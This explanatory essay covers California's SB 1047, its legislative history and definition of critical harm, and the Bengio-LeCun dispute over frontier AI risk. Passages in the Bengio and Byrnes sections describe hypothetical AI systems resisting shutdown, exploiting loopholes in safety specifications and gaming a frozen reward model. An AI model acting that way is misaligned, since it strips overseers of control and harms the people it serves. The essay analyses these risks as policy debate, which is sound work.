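# California's SB 1047 and the disagreement between Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun over frontier AI risk

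## The bill, its supporters and its opponents

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Its formal title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Companies that train such models would have had to test whether the models could help cause a catastrophe, take reasonable care to prevent one, and answer to the state's Attorney General if they did not. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

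The bill split AI researchers as well as companies. Yoshua Bengio, a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal, campaigned for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed it, as did Meta. The two men had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer kinds of AI, and became its scientific director. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year and became executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company he co-founded.

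### Some technical terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, like the ones behind ChatGPT. A frontier model from 2024 may look ordinary two years later.

A model consists mostly of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts these numbers little by little. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so developers guard the weights against theft.

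Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. To count as a "computing cluster" under the bill, machines had to be able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. In practice it would take longer, since no cluster runs at its maximum.

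Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. It usually costs far less than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, but someone else could fine-tune it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot recall the copies afterward. People in the debate mostly called these open-weight models "open source," by analogy with software whose code anyone may read and reuse. Meta had gone further with open weights than its competitors. By August 2024 users had downloaded its Llama model more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

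### What the bill asked of developers

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models above the compute and cost thresholds ("covered models") and to certain modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm," meaning catastrophes such as mass casualties from a weapon that a model had helped someone make. Most of the duties fell on the developer, starting before a model was trained and continuing after its release.

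Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by highly skilled and well-resourced attackers. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. Finally, it had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test the model, what protections it would apply and when it would order a shutdown. These commitments had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had kept them. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The Attorney General could request the unredacted version.

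The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm or materially helping someone to cause it, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer made that judgment without needing advance approval from a state agency, and was accountable for it afterwards.

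The bill's other duties applied for as long as the model stayed in use. From January 1, 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted audit report. A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. Safety incidents were events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, a serious failure of a model's controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

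The bill also protected whistleblowers. Developers could not stop employees, contractors or unpaid advisers from taking concerns about critical harm to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, even if the company had broken no law. The bill covered lawful conduct in response to a complaint made in June 2024, when more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google argued in an open letter that existing protections covered only illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens by quoting AI company employees on those risks, and The Markup attributed the bill's wider protections to that committee's recommendation.

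The bill also covered companies that operate large computing clusters. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how they paid, assess whether they intended to train such a model, and be able to cut off the machines. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry, and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, subject to the board's approval.

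The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that could not afford their own. That plan would have taken effect only if the legislature later funded it.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener became interested in the subject in 2023, when he attended "AI salons" in San Francisco with young researchers and entrepreneurs. That September he proposed a first outline of AI legislation, and he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024.

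| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | none |
| May 21 | The Senate passes it | 32 to 1 |
| August 28 | The Assembly passes an amended version | 48 to 16 |
| August 29 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30 to 9 |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | none |

In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the final Senate vote in late August as 29 to 9, one vote fewer than the legislature recorded.

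Senate committees advanced the bill with no votes against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and legislators had amended it eight times by early July. Opposition gathered in June and July, after the first Senate vote. Wiener told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is." Newsom did not take a public position. At a symposium in May, he had warned against overregulation but also spoken of a duty to lead.

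The largest changes came in mid-August, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Earlier versions would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) compares the versions and shows that legislators removed both provisions. Developers would instead submit an ordinary statement to the Attorney General, and the Government Operations Agency would take over part of the division's work. The committee tightened one requirement, moving the start of yearly audits from 2028 to 2026, but softened the standard of care that developers had to meet.

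Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The legislature did not override the veto by the November 30 deadline.

### Who stood where

Three organizations sponsored the bill alongside Wiener. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice is a youth movement for AI regulation. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group that, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, came up with CalCompute.

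Bengio's best-known allies were fellow academics. On August 7 he wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature with Hinton, who had left Google the year before; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it required no license and left companies to assess their own risks. Large developers had already voluntarily promised many of the same measures, but the professors did not think companies would keep those promises when they had commercial incentives to break them. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed the bill. In September at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI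 companies, including Meta, urged Newsom in a letter to sign it.

Other prominent AI researchers also opposed the bill. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told Goldman that there were sensible proposals for AI regulation but that this was not one of them. He wanted laws against particular harmful uses, such as pornographic deepfakes. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose work helped start the modern era of image recognition, argued against the bill in a Fortune article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy institute, summarized her objection as a concern that the bill would stifle innovation. Nine days later, Bengio replied to her in the same magazine with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He expressed "enormous respect" for her science but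 disagreed with her about the bill.

Investors and companies supplied the opposition's money and organization. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an open letter against the bill, as did Y Combinator, which funds and trains young startups. Y Combinator's letter, signed by more than 130 founders, included the claim that software developers might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this because the bill's only criminal liability at that point was for perjury (lying to the state). The August amendments removed that liability too. Meta, Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that it would deter innovation and discourage the release of open models like Llama. Several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, asked for the bill's defeat.

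Some critics suspected that the large AI companies wanted regulation because it would burden their smaller rivals more than themselves. Three of the largest companies opposed SB 1047, which makes it hard to believe that the bill originated this way. Their opposition doesn't settle whether the bill would have burdened smaller companies more. Wiener responded to that concern by pointing to the $100 million threshold, which few startups could reach.

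Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, had mixed views on the bill. He said that making developers more accountable was in line with his company's positions. But he complained that the drafters had considered only large companies with products to sell, when coalitions of researchers and public bodies also train large models.

### Anthropic's change of position

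Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, changed its position more than any other company. It was known for caution about AI, so its reluctance to support the bill in early summer surprised people. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the bill came too early and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. In July the company took the formal position "Support if Amended." It objected mainly to the Frontier Model Division, which it expected to issue rigid instructions in a field where nobody yet knew the best practices, and to the state's power to penalize a company before any harm had happened.

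The August amendments met many of these requests but left out many others. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal, and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs." Amodei, who signed the letter, added that the company was not certain of this. He saw the main benefit as requiring every large developer to adopt a safety protocol and be honest with the public about it. At the time some companies had none, and nothing stopped the others from misdescribing theirs. He still had doubts about the rules for auditors, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and the customer checks. He also blamed the bill's supporters for part of the hostility to it, saying they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process.

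Many accounts list Anthropic as a supporter after this date, which is somewhat stronger than what Amodei wrote. The letter matters chiefly as evidence of how hard the bill would be to comply with, because Anthropic would have been subject to it and judged the burden feasible. Anthropic already had a safety protocol, which may have made compliance easier, but by Anthropic's own description Google and OpenAI had similar protocols and still opposed the bill.

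### Connections between the participants

Several people in the dispute had ties to organizations with a stake in it. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away the weights of its models and lobbied against the bill. Li had founded a startup with money from a16z. On the other side, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored the bill and campaigned for it. Its parent nonprofit received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a threat to human survival. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, also advised Musk's xAI. He had held shares in an AI company and, according to Astral Codex Ten, gave them up when opponents called them a conflict of interest. Wiener's office publicized Bengio's article in a press release.

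These ties are reasons to check what each side claimed about the bill. They explain less about Bengio and LeCun, who debated each other on the dangers of AI in Toronto in June 2023, before Wiener had proposed any law on the subject.

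## Why Bengio and LeCun judged the risk differently

Bengio and LeCun had worked together long before they argued about SB 1047. In 2014 they set up a research program on learning in machines and brains, as LeCun told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023). Bengio still called him a friend in his essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024). Both men admitted that they had been surprised by language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in huge amounts of text. Bengio concluded that he could no longer trust his sense of how far away human-level AI was, while LeCun thought the models' fluency made them look more intelligent than they were.

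### Bengio's argument for acting early

Bengio gave his reasons in essays from 2023 and 2024, and in the professors' letter of August 7, 2024. Together they make this argument:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast, and faster than most researchers expected.
2. People could misuse more capable systems to attack infrastructure or make weapons. Systems that act on their own add to the danger, because nobody knows how to make them reliably do what their developers intend.
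3. Nobody knows when the worst dangers will arrive. It could be years and not decades, and laws themselves take years to put in place.
4. Companies racing for market share have strong incentives to spend too little on safety.
5. So California should require basic precautions from the largest developers now, and SB 1047 asks for little more than the minimum.

In June 2023, Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at a vast range of tasks. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, he would have said 20 to 100 years. These ranges are personal judgments, and he later wrote that nobody has a quantitative model of future progress in AI. He also described one way progress could speed up. If a company trained an AI that matched the best human AI researchers, it could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, just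 as one GPT-4 serves millions of users, and the copies could work on building a better AI.

The danger from autonomous systems, or agents, comes from how they pursue goals. In May 2023, Bengio wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that language models had "little or no agency." But programmers had already built Auto-GPT, which turns a language model into a system that works toward a goal. Such a system has to form subgoals, and some subgoals are useful for almost any purpose. For example, an agent can't finish its task if people switch it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

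Instructions to behave well may not prevent this. Bengio imagines people giving an AI a goal along with a safety specification written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily reach the goal under every reading of the specification, all goes well. If it can't, it will search for a reading that permits what it needs to do, as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in a tax code. A more capable AI would be better at finding them. In his most extreme example, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because they didn't define harm clearly enough. Bengio acknowledged that scientists disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

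Bengio also argued that a developer keeps the profit from a risky model, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. He compared this to fossil fuel companies and the climate, and to drug companies before regulators required safety tests. He told TIME that he doubted companies would solve the risks while "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization." In his Fortune article, he added that turning voluntary promises into law would level the playing field. A company that spends money on testing would then lose less ground to one that doesn't.

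### Why this bill in particular

Someone could accept all of this and still want a different law. In 2023, Bengio had suggested stronger measures, including licensing and giving international organizations control of the most powerful systems. The letter therefore needed an argument that SB 1047's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Bengio and colleagues argued that the bill's burdens were light, pointing to the $100 million threshold and describing the bill as less restrictive than comparable rules in Europe and China. They did not expect companies to leave the state, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. They also thought safety checks would raise public confidence, which the industry needed. They would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies. They complained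 that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers."

One of the letter's arguments is weaker than the rest. Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction, and the professors replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This reply works only if the burden on companies is small, which the two sides disputed. Testing, audits and paperwork cost money even if no catastrophe ever comes, and a company may reasonably worry about how a court will judge its precautions.

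Bengio also wrote in Fortune that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework," yet he and his co-signers praised the bill as light-touch partly because developers would assess their own risks. Yearly outside audits would have eased this tension without removing it, since the auditor would check whether a developer had complied, but the developer would still decide whether a model was safe to release.

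### LeCun's argument against regulating now

LeCun made his case in pieces: a position paper from 2022, his Senate testimony and short posts on X. Put together, they suggest this argument:

1. Language models reason and plan poorly and do not understand the physical world. An AI would need these abilities to be dangerous on its own.
2. Giving machines these abilities is hard, and many people at AI companies overestimate how soon they will manage it.
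3. People will design the machines that have them, and can build in objectives that keep the machines safe.
4. Regulating AI development now would slow research and leave a few companies in control of the technology.
5. So SB 1047 is premature, and California should not adopt it.

LeCun described the missing abilities most fully in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), published five months before ChatGPT. He asks why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems remain less reliable after millions of practice runs in simulators and a great deal of hand-written code. His explanation is that the teenager already has a world model, an internal sense of how things behave. Someone who understands roughly how heavy objects move can tell, without first skidding off a road, that taking a bend too fast is dangerous.

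He proposed a machine with a world model of its own. It would plan in a loop:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts what would follow from them.
4. A cost module scores the predicted outcome, with a high score meaning discomfort.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the score, carries out the first action or first few, and the loop begins again.

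Engineers have used a similar method, called model-predictive control, for decades. Training the world model is the difficult part. The world is not fully predictable, so the model has to represent several possible futures. It should also work at several levels of detail, just as someone planning a trip thinks about the flight before deciding how to walk to the door. LeCun listed these as open problems.

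In his testimony, LeCun applied the same standard to language models. He said that they had limited abilities to reason and that even the most powerful AI systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence." He pointed out that a child can easily learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, but no domestic robot could do the same. His view had apparently changed little by the following autumn. Lecture slides by Wollowski (2024), *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quote him as calling the models' planning and knowledge of the world very limited.

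LeCun's safety proposal is part of the design. Half of the cost module, the "intrinsic cost," is hard-wired, so the machine cannot change it by learning. Designers could use it to make the machine uncomfortable around people in pain or when it handles dangerous tools. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that breaking hard-coded behavioral rules could also count as discomfort. The other half, the "critic," learns to predict future discomfort. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on the design, compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture and other people.

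LeCun's posts about the bill were mostly about the harm he thought it would do. In June 2024 he asked whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" (Lovely 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). On July 12, in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he called the bill "ignominious" and said it would slow or stop innovation and "essentially kill open source AI." In an earlier post addressed to Hinton, Bengio and Russell, he warned that regulating open research could lead to a different catastrophe, with a few companies in control of AI (The Decoder, *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*).

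LeCun was open to some rules. Speaking in the Senate, he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and standards for testing models, and praised the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House. Bengio wanted such commitments written into law.

### The "distorted view" remark

On September 9, 2024, AI company employees who backed the bill wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks," according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Hinton then endorsed their statement. LeCun responded on September 11, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, with his best-known comment on the bill's supporters.

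LeCun wrote that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, VentureBeat reported. He blamed their inexperience, their naivety about how difficult the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead" and of its ability to make fast progress. This criticism of employees fits Bengio less well, since he had no employer whose lead he could overestimate and had worked on neural networks for as long as most people in the field. LeCun was also explaining why supporters might be wrong without giving evidence that they were. That evidence would have to come from his technical argument.

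### Where the two arguments conflict

Bengio and LeCun agreed on more than their public exchanges suggest. Both thought that human-level AI was possible. Bengio wrote in 2023 that AI was still "missing fundamental pieces," and in 2024 that chatbots did not reason or plan as well as people. He and LeCun disagreed about how large the gap was. Bengio pointed out that AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, already planned better than people within that game. He suggested that the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge and language with AlphaGo's planning. LeCun thought the missing piece was a world model, learned largely by observation, and he believed nobody yet knew how to train a good one.

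A poll that Bengio proposed in his 2023 FAQ helps to locate the disagreement. It asks for the probabilities of four statements, assuming that regulation does not change:

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- B: If so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people want.
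- D: If B or C happens, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating them as independent. If someone gives A 50%, B 10%, C 20% and D 90%, the risk is 1.4%. A skeptic might accept the figures for B and D but give A only 5%, thinking superhuman AI is much further off, and C only 2%, thinking designers can make it safe. The risk then falls to about 0.06%, less than a twentieth as much. These numbers are only illustrations, but LeCun's arguments about difficulty and design bear mainly on A and C. They bear much less on B, since the person who chooses a hard-wired objective could choose a harmful one.

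The disagreement over C may be the deepest, because the pace of progress won't settle it. Steve Byrnes, who researches how to give AI safe motivations, examined LeCun's design in detail in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that a brain-like machine of this kind could be safe in principle, but argues that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost module to make it so. Several of the drives LeCun mentions could even do harm. For example, a machine that dislikes running out of power has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging.

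Byrnes also considers the obvious fix of rewarding the machine for being around happy people. Suppose human workers label video clips by how happy the people in them look, and engineers train a scoring model on the labels and freeze it inside the machine. The machine could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin. It might also discover odd textures in a video that fool the scoring model. Freezing the model would not help, because the machine would be searching for exactly the cases its designers had not foreseen. This problem is close to Bengio's point about loopholes. LeCun does not answer it in his paper, which he presented as a vision and not a finished plan. Byrnes doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable, but LeCun's paper gives little reason to count on a solution.

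The two men also differed on what to do while such questions remain open. Bengio thought that anyone who said there was nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. He cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing harm on the scale of human extinction, and said that 5% was far too high to dismiss. He said he used to think it was too early to write sensible safety rules for AI, as it would have been for airplanes before the Wright brothers flew, but that a technology with over 100 million users was well past that stage.

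LeCun's argument about autonomy doesn't address much of what SB 1047 was meant to prevent, which was people using models as tools, for instance to help make a weapon. The person supplies the goal and much of the planning, so a model could be dangerous in this way even if it couldn't plan and act on its own. Determining whether models of the time gave such people much help requires evidence about weapons and cyberattacks.

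The bill's scope also bears on the charge that it was premature. In June 2024 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME that no existing system would fall under it. Supporters could therefore say that it imposed nothing on the models LeCun was describing and prepared for stronger ones. Opponents could object that the legislature was writing rules for systems nobody had seen.

### How the forecasts have held up

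The professors wrote in their letter that removing the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake," and predicted that this would become more evident "within a year," when companies released the next generation of systems. LeCun gave no date, but he clearly expected slower progress than the companies' employees did.

The professors were right about the pace of progress. The day after LeCun's remark, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In March 2025 the nonprofit METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, in which Kwa, West and colleagues compared models with skilled people, mostly on software tasks. The best model they tested succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people around 50 minutes. The length of tasks that the best models could complete at that rate had doubled roughly every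 seven months since 2019. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students.

By the end of 2026, the best models had advanced much further and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's Claude model. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of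 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These results count heavily against LeCun's claim that supporters had a distorted view of near-term progress. They also weaken his premise about planning, because a model that works for hours on a large program has to break the job into parts, notice when something fails and try another way. Bengio's guess that a language model's knowledge would combine with planning skill looks better, even though the new models do not work the way AlphaGo did. LeCun's view of employers' leads was better supported, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models among the strongest at the end of 2026.

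LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better. Proofs and programs are made of text, and a computer can check them, so a model can make a thousand wrong attempts with little consequence. Loading a dishwasher has neither advantage, and mistakes break plates. Progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model has the kind of world model LeCun described, but it does show that a system can do a lot of difficult intellectual work before anyone has settled that question.

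The results are weaker evidence about danger. The Riemann proof shows what a model can do when people give it a goal and a mathematician guides it. Alpöge described steering the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line," as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof does not show that a model would pursue its own goals or resist being switched off, or how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon. High capability removes one reason for thinking these dangers remote, but establishing whether they are real requires testing the models for them.

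For the same reason, only half of the letter's forecast has clearly come true. More capable systems did arrive within a year, but the letter also predicted that the loss of the bill would look like a more evident mistake. That depends on whether the bill's safeguards would have prevented harm that other measures did not, which capability scores don't measure. Bengio's range for superhuman AI, 5 to 20 years from 2023, doesn't begin until 2028. His statement that catastrophic risks "could emerge within years" was about a possibility, so a few years without a catastrophe would not refute it.

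LeCun's case now has to rest more on the claim that AI can be designed to be safe than on the claim that capable agents are decades away. If they were decades away, a law could wait while researchers learned how to give them safe objectives. But agents already do a day's work unsupervised, so there is much less time, and Byrnes's question about what to put in the cost module is more pressing.

### Where each man has gone since

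Both men have kept working on the designs they thought safer. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that agents were dangerous and that researchers should start by building AI that is not an agent. Such a system would have no goals of its own, but it could judge and monitor agents that do, and might eventually show how to build safe ones. He also said he had known the arguments about AI safety for years but did not take them seriously until ChatGPT appeared and he began to think about his children's future.

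LeCun has continued to work on world models. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, he said that he was no longer very interested in language models, and that the harder problems were understanding the physical world, memory, reasoning and planning. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) cites several recent papers he co-authored, including one on planning with a world model learned from images and another on learning such a model directly from pixels. If this research succeeds, AI will have the abilities whose absence he once gave as a reason not to worry, and its safety will depend on the objectives its designers give it.

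## What the bill counted as catastrophic harm

SB 1047 used "critical harm" to cover both catastrophes that people cause with a model's help and those that a model causes by acting on its own. This definition determined what developers had to test for before releasing a model.

### The definition

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical harm in section 22602(g) of the final bill:

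- The weapons clause covered mass casualties that result when someone makes or uses a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon.
- The cyberattack clause covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model had to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it.
- The autonomy clause covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision. The conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It also had to be something that would be a crime if a human did it, and specifically a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime counted too.
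- The catch-all clause covered other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity."

The bill did not define "mass casualties," but SB 53 later set a figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The weapons clause required mass casualties and had no alternative threshold for damage in dollars, so a radiological attack that killed nobody but made a city center unusable could have counted only under the catch-all clause.

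A harm counted only if a covered model or covered model derivative had "caused or materially enabled" it. The June version had required only "caused or enabled." The bill did not define the new phrase, but *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges would probably have considered whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause," meaning that the attacker would not have caused the harm without it. If a trained chemist used a model to tidy up notes for a fully planned attack, the model would not have materially enabled the attack.

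### What the bill excluded

The most important of the three exclusions was for harm caused by information in a model's output that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources. It was a version of the idea known in the debate over open models as marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do.

An earlier draft had a broader exclusion, counting only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June 2024 that this might exempt a robot's stabbing spree, since its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee limited the exclusion to information but admitted that the result was imperfect, partly because the information online might itself have come from another advanced AI.

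The final wording only partly solved that problem. It excluded other covered models as independent sources of information, but not smaller models below the bill's thresholds. SB 53 has a stricter rule. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill, the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model.

The bill also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to what the software could do. Finally, it excluded harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

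### Four test cases

If a model told someone which poisons are the most lethal, using information found in any toxicology textbook, and that person went on to kill many people, the deaths would fall under the weapons clause but be exempt under the public-information exclusion. By contrast, Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it would be a critical harm if a model did an expert's work of synthesizing obscure virology papers and someone used the result in an attack, even if every paper was public.

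Calvin's reading fits the words "ordinary person," which legislators added in August. But a developer could have argued that anyone with an internet connection can read each paper, and that the exclusion applies to each fact in the papers separately. A court would have had to decide whether "information" meant the separate facts or the assembled answer.

In another case, criminals download a covered model, fine-tune it to stop it refusing, and attack a chain of California hospitals. Few people die, but the attack causes $600 million in damage. The cyberattack clause covers this if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. General advice about computer security would not be enough. The case then depends on the last exclusion, which requires that the release of the model materially enabled the attack. Calvin wrote that a developer would not be responsible if the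 attackers could have made an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. This test gets harder to apply as the number of capable models grows, because every developer can say that the criminals would have used someone else's.

The hospital case also exposes what looks like a drafting error. The bill's list of covered model derivatives included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) put it at under $2.50 and 45 minutes for open models of the time. Read literally, the list would exclude the criminals' copy unless they had also combined it with other software. The error might not have changed the outcome, because attackers usually would have done so, and prosecutors could also have argued that the original model enabled the harm.

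If an unsupervised AI agent broke into accounts and stole $600 million, the theft would count as a critical harm under the autonomy clause, because theft requires intent and the loss is above the threshold. A $40 million theft would be serious but not a critical harm. The June version of the clause probably wouldn't have covered even the larger theft, because it required a "serious or violent felony," and California's list of serious felonies includes grand theft only when it involves a firearm.

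The clause treated a model's conduct as if a human had done it, so nobody would have had to prove that the model intended anything. This answers an Ars Technica writer, quoted in Slashdot's *From Sci-Fi To State Law*, who objected that words like "intent" suggested a degree of agency that language models did not have. The model also would not have had to choose its own goal. If a thief had given it the order and walked away, it would still have been acting with limited supervision.

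The last case is a flood of deepfakes that misleads voters before an election. It involves no weapon or cyberattack, and deceiving voters does not in itself cause the deaths or property loss that the autonomy clause requires, so only the catch-all clause could apply. Misleading voters is a grave harm, but it is hard to call it a harm to public safety comparable to mass casualties. The argument for applying the clause would be much stronger if a faked video set off riots in which many people died.

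Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, objected that the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as deepfakes, misinformation and discrimination. Wiener told Goldman, "You can't do everything in one bill." In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) listed nine other bills on such problems, including three on election material. Those three required labels on AI-made political advertisements, made large platforms block or label deceptive fakes, and prohibited people from distributing them in campaigns. Newsom signed all three in September 2024, but a federal judge struck down the platform and distribution rules in August 2025.

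### The "science fiction" objection

Many opponents thought the listed catastrophes were too unlikely to justify a law. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil," partly because making weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, Andrew Ng complained that startups would have to hire lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks." Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, was less hostile but also doubted that the benefits were worth the costs. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he said the risk of rogue AI was "significantly overstated" because people confused sounding intelligent with being intelligent.

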